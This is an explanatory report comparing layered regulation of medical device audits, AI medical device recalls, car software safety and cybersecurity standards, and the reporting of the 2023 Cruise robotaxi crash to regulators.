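A manufacturer that sells in several countries may face a separate quality audit for each. The Medical Device Single Audit Program replaces these with one audit that covers the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The regulators authorise private organisations to audit against ISO 13485 and each country's additional rules. Canada has required most manufacturers to use the programme since 2019. The FDA accepts its reports in place of routine inspections but can still inspect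 a factory if it suspects a problem.

The EU is only an observer in the programme, but 13 of its notified bodies also audit for it. They have issued more than 1,600 European certificates through combined audits. The Commission thinks closer involvement would simplify procedures and help European firms compete.

Merging audits should cut a firm's overhead, but it could also remove a chance to find a fault. If five separate auditors each have an independent 30% chance of noticing that a firm ignores complaints, at least one will notice 83% of the time. A merged audit with as much effort as two of the old ones would notice 51% of the time under the same assumptions.

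The real loss is probably smaller, because five auditors who apply the same standard to the same complaint log would together notice a problem less than 83% of the time. The merged team may also have time to follow a problem that five hurried auditors would each have dropped. However, if a company deceives the single auditor, as PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, it deceives every regulator that relies on the report.

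Nobody appears to have published a good test of whether the programme changed incidents, recalls or the number of serious faults that auditors find. Canada's compulsory switch might allow a before-and-after comparison, but most manufacturers had to move at about the same time, so there are few similar firms to compare them with. The number of combined certificates shows that merging audits is practical, but the case that merging them preserves safety still rests on how the audits are designed.

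## AI medical devices recalled in the United States

Outsiders can rarely see the evidence behind European approvals, but the FDA publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorised, summaries of the evidence behind them and a database of recalls. Researchers have linked these records to see which devices manufacturers later recalled. Nearly all of them were subject to the same two layers of American regulation: a review before sale, and rules on how the manufacturer controls design and production.

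### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 877 of 903 AI devices (97%) had reached the market through the 510(k) procedure. A manufacturer using this route has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on the market, rather than prove from scratch that the device is safe and effective. High-risk devices usually need premarket approval, which is much stricter.

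FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications (510(k))* (2018) explains the test. Suppose the maker of the lung cancer software chooses as its predicate an older program that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. The FDA first checks that the two programs have the same intended use. If they also have the same technological characteristics, they are equivalent. If the technology differs, perhaps because the new program uses a neural network, the FDA considers whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the application fails. Otherwise, the manufacturer must show that its program is as safe and effective as the old one. Laboratory tests and software checks are often enough to show this, and 510(k) applications typically include no clinical data.

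The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. If each new program found 98% as many tumours as its predicate, and reviewers accepted each difference as negligible, the tenth program after the original would find only 82% as many as the original. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) warn that small risks can build up in this way. They also cite research that traced a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) back to devices without AI.

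### One quality standard from February 2026

The second layer is the FDA's quality-system rules, which date from 1978 and cover areas such as design, production and servicing. Reviewers do not normally check compliance with these rules when deciding whether to clear a device. In a set of answers to manufacturers' questions, last updated in 2005, the FDA said that most 510(k) applications needed no proof of compliance and that it did not require an inspection before clearance. A firm could therefore start selling a device before any inspector had examined how the firm operated.

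Manufacturers that also sold abroad usually had to meet ISO 13485, the quality standard used in Europe. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) describes that standard and the agency's own requirements as "substantially similar" and acknowledges that complying with both duplicated work. Some firms ran separate internal audits and management reviews for each. Since 2 February 2026 the American rules have incorporated ISO 13485, with a few additions. The FDA estimated net savings of about $532 million a year. It expected a similar level of assurance about quality, so it forecast mainly less paperwork and faster access to devices.

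The FDA has merged its quality rules with ISO 13485 but still inspects firms itself. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, a set of answers for manufacturers, an ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a firm from inspection. Inspectors can now also see internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rules kept from them. These records could lead inspectors to problems that a firm has found but not fixed, but staff may write them less frankly now that inspectors can read them. The recall studies all use data from before the change, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

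### Sixty recalled devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 events. The team counted a recall covering two devices as two events, so there were probably fewer than 182 separate faults.

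The table shows the main causes, as the manufacturers described them.

| Cause | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Early recalls suggest faults that more testing before sale might have found. But the FDA had authorised more than a fifth of the devices since the start of 2023, too recently for a late recall. That would raise the share of early recalls even if AI devices failed no sooner than others.

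Lee and colleagues then used the FDA's summaries to sort the devices by clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their data. A device could have no validation, a retrospective test on existing data, or a prospective trial that collected new data. The researchers compared the groups' odds of recall, which are the chance of a recall divided by the chance of no recall.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio for recall | Plausible range |
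|---|---|---|
| No reported clinical validation | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Maker is a publicly traded company | 5.9 | 2.4 to 14.6 |

For example, if manufacturers recalled 4% of validated devices, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that they recalled about 10% of those without reported validation. Each ratio adjusts for the other characteristic, the device's medical specialty, and whether the FDA cleared it before 2020 or later. Devices without reported validation also averaged more recalls each, at 3.4, compared with 1.9 for retrospectively validated devices and 2.0 for prospectively validated ones.

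Much of this validation evidence is limited. A firm that ran its software on a few hundred stored scans counts as having validated it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The link Lee and colleagues found therefore mostly reflects whether a manufacturer had reported testing its product's accuracy on patient data, and hardly ever whether the product had improved anyone's health.

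### A second study with wider margins

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024. Ren and colleagues separated devices whose summaries stated that there had been no clinical study from devices whose summaries didn't say whether there had been one.

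They also estimated a typical device's chance of being recalled within a year, varying only its clinical evidence. The device combined software with hardware and had no reported problems.

| Clinical study in the FDA summary | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
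| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

In the raw counts, devices without a reported study were about three times as likely to be recalled, but most of that difference disappears after adjustment for other characteristics. The main finding was that missing information was associated with a higher rate of recall. The estimated ratio was 1.39, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1 (no difference). Ren and colleagues treated an increase as supported if its probability was at least 80%, a looser standard than most medical studies use.

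Adjusting for problems that users and manufacturers reported after sale may also have removed some of the effect of poor testing on recalls. If poor testing lets a fault through, the fault leads to reports, and the reports lead to a recall, then holding the reports constant hides part of the harm done by poor testing. The model also pulls weak effects towards zero, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. The true association could therefore be stronger than 1.39, but 43 recalled devices are too few to tell.

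The two studies also do not confirm each other independently. Both started from the FDA's list and relied on the same summaries, so most of the devices must be the same. Yet one study counted 60 recalled devices and the other 43, within three months of each other. New recalls may explain some of the gap, but differences in how the teams matched devices to recalls probably explain more. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a later tool, the number of patients in a device's trials was the strongest predictor of recall. Its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' data, so its agreement with their findings is weak support.

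### Faults in software design

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the root causes of 162 recalls of AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 1997 and March 2024. Software design was the leading cause, accounting for 68 recalls (42%), compared with 7% of the 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices.

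Most of those other devices contain little or no software, so software-related devices are a fairer comparison. Software design caused 32% of recalls of software-related devices, but that share is inflated because the team found some of these recalls by searching for the word "software" in the stated cause. Manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the AI recalls, and software design caused 54% of the rest.

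Quality-system rules are meant to catch design errors by requiring firms to plan, test and document their designs. The recalls show that firms working under these rules still released faulty software, but not how many other faults the rules prevented.

The category also covers errors that have little to do with AI and that ordinary software can make too. Lin and colleagues list examples including software that flipped images, opened the wrong patient's scans or miscalculated a radiation dose. A study of how many tumours a program finds might miss all three errors, but a trial in a working hospital would be more likely to expose them.

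### Other reasons for the link with testing

Recalls depend partly on whether anyone notices and reports a fault. Lin and colleagues looked at 691 AI devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 36 with reported adverse events (39%), compared with 26 of the other 655 (4%). Faulty devices attract more reports, but some faults are much easier to notice than others. Staff know at once if a scanner's locking mechanism jams, but a missed tumour may never be discovered. The recall database therefore probably undercounts the failures that clinical validation is best placed to find.

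How hospitals use a device also matters. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem reported for the 43 recalled devices was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, which affected 12 of them. Faults also have more chances to appear in a widely used product.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Widespread use may explain much of this difference. Larger companies may have more products in hospitals, and more staff to record complaints and start recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push publicly traded companies to launch too quickly. The analysis did not adjust for the number of units in use, and being publicly traded is only a rough sign of size. If large firms report validation less often, some of the effect of size could therefore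 appear as an effect of missing validation.

Hardware is another possible explanation. In Windecker and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with equipment (12%), but only 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2%). Equipment can fail for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include a probe with a handle that could crack, a device with low battery life, and scanners whose lubricating grease left marks on images of the head. If makers of scanners report clinical studies less often than makers of diagnostic software, devices without reported studies would be recalled more often even if the studies prevented no recalls.

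Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type but not hardware. Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware, which raised the recall rate more than fourfold, but not company type. A study that adjusted for both, and for the number of units in use, would be a much better test.

The summaries record what firms reported, and a firm may have tested its software on patients without reporting the study. Still, devices with no information about a study had almost the same recall rate as devices reported to have none, which suggests that firms that gave no information usually had no study or a weak one. Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA also monitors devices in ways the public cannot see.

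### The same regimes with different evidence

All these devices had FDA authorisation, and their manufacturers normally have quality-system duties. The number of compliance regimes barely varied between devices, so the studies cannot estimate the effect of adding another. They can show only that devices under the same rules had different recall records, and that the devices also differed in whether the manufacturer had reported testing them on patients or patient data.

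Another audit of the quality system would not reveal the lung cancer software's trouble with older X-ray machines unless somebody had run the program on their scans. Hwang and colleagues found more safety alerts under Europe's looser evidence requirements, which supports the recall findings. Their study covered an earlier period and different kinds of devices, so its support is more independent than the support the AI studies give one another.

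Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective testing, or issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Either change would strengthen the existing review instead of adding another assessor. Manufacturers have little reason to test this way voluntarily because, as Abulibdeh and colleagues point out, insurers may pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they help patients. Prospective trials also cost money and delay sales, and the recall studies are too small and too open to other explanations to show how many faults such trials would prevent.

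## Car software under safety and cybersecurity standards

The standards for medical devices share much of their evidence, but those for car software differ more from one another because most address different causes of harm. One covers faults in the car's electronics and software, another covers systems that work as designed but misjudge the road, and others cover hacking.

Automatic emergency braking falls under all of these standards. A radar and a camera monitor the road ahead, and software compares their data. If the software detects an imminent collision, it warns the driver and applies the brakes.

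| Rules | Question for emergency braking | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if a part or a program malfunctions? | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 | What if everything works but the system misreads the scene? | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | What if the system relies on an AI model? | Voluntary specification |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | What if somebody attacks the car? | Voluntary standard |
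| UN Regulation 155 | Can the carmaker prevent, detect and respond to attacks? | Law in the EU and other places that apply it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Can the carmaker change the software safely after sale? | Law in the EU and other places that apply it |

### Braking for no reason

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, the discipline of preventing harm caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. They list the malfunctions that could hurt someone and score each one in three ways:

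- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4, according to how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (easy to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that engineers can find the integrity level by adding the scores. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives no integrity level, and the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough.

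The table applies this method to unwanted braking. The ratings are illustrations, not a carmaker's own.

| Unwanted braking | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking on a motorway with traffic close behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| The same, but the system lets go after a fraction of a second | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | C |
| Full braking on a town street | S2 | E4 | C2 | 8 | B |
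| Braking at walking pace in a car park | S1 | E4 | C1 | 6 | None |

The scores depend on judgement. A team that scored the motorway case one step lower on all three scales would reach level A instead of D.

The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard unless there is an obstacle ahead", and derive detailed requirements from it. They might limit how long the system can brake, or let it brake only if the camera and radar agree. Requiring agreement makes unwanted braking rarer but missed braking more common, because either sensor can now block the command. If the system fails to brake, the driver can still do so, but a driver behind may have no time to react to a sudden stop.

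### A misread scene

Under ISO 26262, a hazard comes from behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this implicitly assumes a system is safe if it carries out its design perfectly. Emergency braking can violate that assumption. If a metal sign above the road reflects the radar beam and the camera software mistakes the shadow below it for a stopped lorry, the car brakes hard at 110 km/h even though nothing has broken.

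ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for design weaknesses and the conditions that expose them, such as low sun, spray or unusual road signs. They then improve the system, restrict its use or test it further.

The driver behind faces the same danger whether a broken chip or a shadow caused the braking, so engineers can reuse much of the first analysis. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which compares standards for automated driving, found that ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. This saves work, but the two analyses then share evidence. If engineers underrate the danger of braking on a motorway, the mistake can affect both.

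It is hard to decide when to stop searching for dangerous driving scenarios. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the research, calls it practically impossible to identify every weakness and every condition that triggers one. It recommends searching until the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which requires an estimate of that risk. Engineers can estimate how often a chip fails by testing thousands of chips, but no such test shows how often a metal sign, a low sun and a lorry-shaped shadow will coincide. Some studies use records of human driving instead, and the review lists better estimates as a task for future research.

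Machine learning makes the task harder still, because a neural network that recognises pedestrians contains no rule for what a pedestrian looks like. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in cars, including their training data, testing, monitoring and retraining. The specification, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), describes itself as adapting ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI, and it leaves hazard analysis to those standards.

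The specification requires engineers to examine the data directly, which could reveal a gap such as the missing scans from older X-ray machines in the lung cancer example. But ISO states that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification instead offers principles for building a safety argument for each project, so two carmakers could both follow it and produce very different evidence. The EU AI Act does not resolve this either, because it applies to cars mainly through vehicle approval law.

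### The Jeep Cherokee

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over a mobile network while a journalist was driving it on a highway. From a laptop miles away, they cut power from the engine to the wheels. Later, at low speed, they disabled the brakes.

The researchers got in through the car's Uconnect entertainment unit, made by the supplier Harman. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, some of these units ran services that accepted connections over the Sprint mobile network. From the unit, the researchers could send commands to other parts of the car.

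On 23 July, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software. The American road safety regulator opened an inquiry into the recall the next day, according to a copy of the inquiry summary, *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Fiat Chrysler classed the weakness as a safety defect because unauthorised access could cause a crash without warning.

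Fiat Chrysler knew of no injuries, complaints or accidents from the flaw, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*. The recall therefore addressed a danger that outsiders found before it caused any known injury.

The Jeep's transmission acted on a command that looked genuine, so it had not malfunctioned in the usual sense. The hack does not show whether Fiat Chrysler had followed ISO 26262 carefully. But the edition in force at the time did not cover deliberate attacks, so even a functional safety team that followed it carefully would not have been required to look for an open connection in the entertainment unit.

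Standards and laws took most of a decade to close this gap.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | SAE, an engineering association, publishes a guidebook on car cybersecurity |
| 2018 | A new edition of ISO 26262 requires safety teams to set up communication with cybersecurity teams |
| 2020 | Countries working through the United Nations adopt Regulations 155 and 156 |
| August 2021 | ISO and SAE publish ISO/SAE 21434 |
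| July 2022 | Regulation 155 applies to new types of car in the EU |
| July 2024 | It applies to all new cars in the EU |
| June 2026 | It applies to new types of car in Great Britain |

The last two dates come from *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by VicOne, which sells car security products. The United States does not apply the UN regulations.

### Checking for attacks and updates

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. For emergency braking, it might go like this:

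1. They describe the damage: the car brakes hard on a motorway.
2. They identify a threat that could cause it: someone sends a false braking command.
3. They trace a path for the attack, for example from Bluetooth to the entertainment unit and then to the brake controller.
4. They rate how feasible the attack is.
5. They rate its impact on safety, money, the car's operation and privacy.
6. They combine feasibility and impact into a risk value and decide what to do about it.

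The safety part of the fifth step overlaps with the HARA. A worked example in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) uses safety impact criteria from ISO 26262.

Safety and security analyses treat likelihood differently. If the radar and camera each independently send wrong data in one hour out of 10,000, both will be wrong in one hour out of 100 million. That calculation means little once an attacker can reach the network that carries both signals, because the attacker can falsify them together and choose when. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess warn in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) that safety arguments based on the probability of faults no longer make sense when attacks are possible.

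Regulation 155 makes this kind of analysis a condition of sale. The carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a system for managing cyber risks, and then approval for each type of vehicle. Afterwards it must monitor cars in use for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text, requires the authority or a testing body it appoints to check documents and test a vehicle. The tests sample the carmaker's security measures and focus on the risks that the carmaker's assessment rated high. Testers who follow that assessment may never test for a weakness that the carmaker missed.

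The regulation partly makes up for this with its own list of threats. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker has not considered them all. One item on the list is an unnecessary internet port left open, much like the weakness in the Jeep. The drafters knew about the Jeep when they wrote the list, so this item doesn't show that they anticipated the next kind of attack.

Authorities also have to share each approval and its supporting documents through a UN database, where other countries can question them. This gives a second authority a chance to catch an approval that was too lenient, although it would usually be reviewing the same documents as the first.

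Regulation 156 covers software updates. If a carmaker retrains the camera's neural network and sends the new version to cars already on the road, it has to protect the update from tampering and check whether the change affects anything the authorities approved. The same change may also require new driving tests under ISO 21448, new data checks under ISO/PAS 8800, and a review of the hazard and threat analyses.

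Keeping these records consistent is a large part of the burden. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) asked car industry staff about the structured arguments they write to show that a vehicle is secure. Most participants said the main difficulties were tracing the links between records and working out what a change affects. Finding people with the right skills and suitable tools was also hard.

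Only carmakers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, so they have to pass security requirements on to the suppliers whose parts could create a risk. In the Jeep's case, that would have included Harman.

### Faults and attacks in combination

Separate safety and security analyses can each find that a braking system has a backup, yet miss that a fault and an attack together can stop it from working. *From HARA and TARA to Risk-Based Safety and Security Dependency Testing*, by Trentinaglia, Fockel and colleagues, demonstrates this with a model of emergency braking. In the model, the car still brakes if only the camera data is false or only the radar is faulty. It does not brake if an attacker tampers with the camera data while the radar sends wrong values.

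If the safety and security teams work separately, the safety team might rely on the camera to cover a radar fault while the security team relies on the radar to expose a false camera image. An attacker who can reach many cars does not have to cause the radar fault. If false camera data reached 100,000 cars and the radar was faulty in one car in 1,000, 100 cars would have no emergency braking.

Trentinaglia and colleagues use their analysis to generate tests that check whether a hazard requires both events. If a single event is enough, some protection is not working. Two of the four contributors work for dSPACE, which sells the testing tools. The white paper does not report how many faults the method has found in real cars.

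A combined analysis can also let one safeguard serve both standards. A safety team often adds a checksum, a short number calculated from a message's contents, to detect accidental damage to the message. A security team may add an authentication code, which the sender calculates with a secret key, to detect forgery. Nigam and colleagues note that the authentication code also reveals accidental damage, so the checksum becomes unnecessary.

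But security measures can also slow a safety function. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024), in *TOMSAC*, examined vehicles that drive close together in a convoy and coordinate by radio. Encrypting their messages protects against attackers but takes time. At 108 km/h, a car travels 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds, which matters if the next car is only a few metres ahead. The researchers suggest using lighter encryption or giving safety-critical messages priority.

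*TOMSAC* is a method for finding such conflicts early. The safety, security and development teams compare their requirements at seven points during design, using tables that show which measures help or obstruct one another. The concept phase has 10 tables and product development has 16. Each may be useful, but 26 tables could become safety clutter if staff fill them in only for the auditor.

Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues (2025) use braking systems as their example in *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*. They point out that engineers often carry out the safety analysis (HARA) and the cybersecurity analysis (TARA) separately, which can produce requirements that are impossible to meet together. They classify these clashes but do not test how often they occur in practice.

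*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes a single workflow for the safety and cybersecurity analyses of cars that rely on neural networks, with a shared description of the system and its driving situations. Teams would still set separate safety and security goals and then compare them. The shared description should reduce paperwork and make conflicts easier to see, but an omission from it would affect both analyses.

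Research on combined methods is still immature. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 68 methods, 49 of which did not address how to resolve conflicts, and a 2021 comparison of 14 methods that found no large case studies. They also cite a 2018 survey of European car companies, most of which did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affect each other. That survey predates Regulation 155, so practice may have improved.

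### Doors that open after a crash

Safety engineers want a car's doors to unlock after a crash so that people can get out and rescuers can get in, while security engineers want the doors to stay locked unless the owner opens them. A thief who could imitate a crash could use the safety feature to unlock the doors.

KrASIA's *Why car doors may fail to open after a crash* explains that the doors usually lock briefly when the airbags deploy, to keep the occupants in place. They unlock once the car has stopped, but someone still has to pull a handle to open them.

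*Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) describes a car that disables its whole security system when it detects an accident, and warns that attackers can exploit such responses. It notes that designers usually put safety first when they cannot have both safety and security.

Suppose a car has two crash sensors that each detect 99% of serious crashes, independently of each other. If the doors unlock when either sensor reports a crash, they stay locked in about one in 10,000 serious crashes, but a thief has to fake only one signal. If both sensors must agree, the thief has to fake two signals, but the doors stay locked in about 199 in 10,000 serious crashes. The number of trapped passengers belongs in the safety team's file and the number of stolen cars in the cybersecurity team's file, so neither team can choose well without the other.

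A mechanical handle inside the car avoids part of the conflict because it helps occupants get out without helping a thief get in. China will require doors that occupants can open by hand after a severe collision, power failure or battery fire (China Daily, 2026). The rule applies to newly approved models from 2028 and to existing ones from 2029. Rescuers outside still need a way in if the occupants are unconscious.

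UN Regulation 155 limits how far cybersecurity can override safety. Its requirements may not restrict those of other UN regulations, so a carmaker cannot use cybersecurity to justify breaking a UN rule on doors or brakes.

Security devices can also introduce vulnerabilities. In Southern California, dealers fitted cars with an anti-theft system that thieves could use to unlock the doors over Bluetooth. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (2026) reports that at least 2.2 million cars were vulnerable. The supplier released a fix in July 2026. Because dealers had added the system, a carmaker could easily have left it out of its threat analysis.

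### Models withdrawn from the European market

Several carmakers stopped selling older models in the EU instead of adapting them to Regulation 155. Volkswagen dropped the Up, a small car launched 12 years earlier, and the Transporter T6.1 van, according to Fortune (2024). Porsche ended sales of the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman. CAR magazine's *Cybersecurity and car thefts* (2024) also lists the Renault Zoe.

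Porsche said compliance would have been too costly and slow because it would have meant redeveloping the cars' electrical architecture, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). Thomas Schäfer, the head of the Volkswagen brand, also blamed the cost, DW reported.

The regulation made allowances for older designs. For types first approved before July 2024, a carmaker that could not have developed the car under a certified management system could instead show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity. It could also replace a technically impossible safeguard with another suitable one. The carmakers evidently decided that meeting even these looser requirements was not worth the expense for models near the end of production.

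A withdrawn model was not necessarily easy to hack. Autocar's *Cybersecurity regulations* raises the question of whether non-compliant cars are more vulnerable, and an older car with fewer wireless connections may give attackers fewer ways in. Cars already sold stayed on the road, and Porsche kept selling some of the models in North America. If the loss of a cheap model led some buyers to keep an older car without emergency braking, the rule may have reduced safety somewhat. Nobody appears to have measured this.

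Some of the costs continue long after production ends. A carmaker's cybersecurity system has to cover a vehicle type until the last one is off the road, so a model that leaves production in 2030 could need attention into the 2050s. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a request for UN regulators to explain the legal basis for duties that continue after production and which authority they involve.

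### Evidence that the standards prevent harm

No published study appears to show that following any of these standards reduces crashes, recalls or successful attacks. In the NASA paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway concluded that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "working" would mean. Aviation software has a good safety record, but that alone does not show how much its standards contributed.

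In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), experienced assessors describe cases in which assessors declared software compliant despite signs that it might not be fit for safe use. In one case, a compliant product was in fact unfit. Confidentiality agreements kept the descriptions vague, and the paper covers selected problem cases, so it gives no failure rate. It also predates the car cybersecurity rules.

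The most concrete evidence for threat analysis comes from *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, in which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that uses language models to work out how attackers could reach a particular function. In four industry projects, the tool found 11 critical attack paths. The team confirmed them with penetration tests, which are attempts to break in, and the carmakers and suppliers then fixed them.

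Those 11 attack paths were real weaknesses, so the analysis did more than produce paperwork. But it took penetration tests to prove that the weaknesses were real, and Yang and colleagues were evaluating their own tool. The result also does not show whether an ordinary security test would have found the same paths, or whether criminals would ever have used them.

In a report on 610 car cybersecurity incidents, VicOne blames divided responsibility within companies more than technical blind spots. Many attacks crossed between office computers, online services and the cars themselves, which suggests that a carmaker could pass every test on the vehicle and still be exposed through its own servers. Regulation 155 does include those servers in its list of threats. VicOne sells security products, and the number of known incidents depends on how many companies report them, so these counts do not settle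 whether layering standards improves safety.

Because Regulation 155 took effect in stages, researchers could test its effect by trying to break into similar cars approved before and after the deadline, using the same methods and spending the same number of hours on each. Carmakers' yearly reports to the authorities could also show whether the same kinds of weakness keep returning, but the regulation does not require anyone to publish those reports.

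## A robotaxi crash reported to three regulators

In 2023 Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, operated a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October one of its cars ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). By the following afternoon Cruise had contacted all three agencies with authority over the service, but its staff did not describe the dragging to any of them. Having several regulators could have helped either by preventing the accident or by exposing the incomplete account of it.

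### Who could stop the cars

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether Cruise's cars could drive themselves on public roads. It issued separate permits for testing and for commercial use, which it calls deployment. It could suspend a deployment permit if it judged the cars unsafe or if the company misrepresented safety information.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether Cruise could carry paying passengers. That permission depended on Cruise's DMV permit and lapsed if the DMV suspended it.

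Cruise did not need a permit from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which can investigate defects and fine companies. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars within one day and again on the tenth day. They must also send an update if they learn something important. Each report must describe in writing what happened before, during and after the crash.

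According to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), permit holders had to send the commission a copy of every report that DMV rules required. But Cruise believed that the DMV's collision form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was operating under the deployment permit. On that reading, Cruise owed neither state agency a written description of the crash. The CPUC disagreed, reasoning that the DMV required full disclosure and that failing to inform the DMV also broke the commission's own rule.

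The state agencies had recently made opposing decisions about Cruise. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) let the company expand its driverless service. About a week later, the DMV ordered Cruise to halve its fleet of 300 cars while the agency investigated several incidents, including a crash with a fire engine, according to CalMatters (2023), a California news site.

### Two collisions and a pullover

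*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light changed, a woman entered the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver fled. The impact threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

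The robotaxi stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again, because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and responded by pulling over. It dragged the woman at up to 7.7 mph. Her trapped legs made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car in response. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

### What Cruise told each agency

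Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise dealt with officials. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors. The firm did not interview the regulators.

At 3:45 am on 3 October an engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved after the collision, apparently with the pedestrian under it. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the first official briefing. The company's staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then wait for questions. Notes from their preparation for the NHTSA call describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue".

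| Officials | Contact with Cruise on 3 October | Did they discuss the dragging? | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call at 10:30 am, with connection problems | No | 3 October, 1:40 pm |
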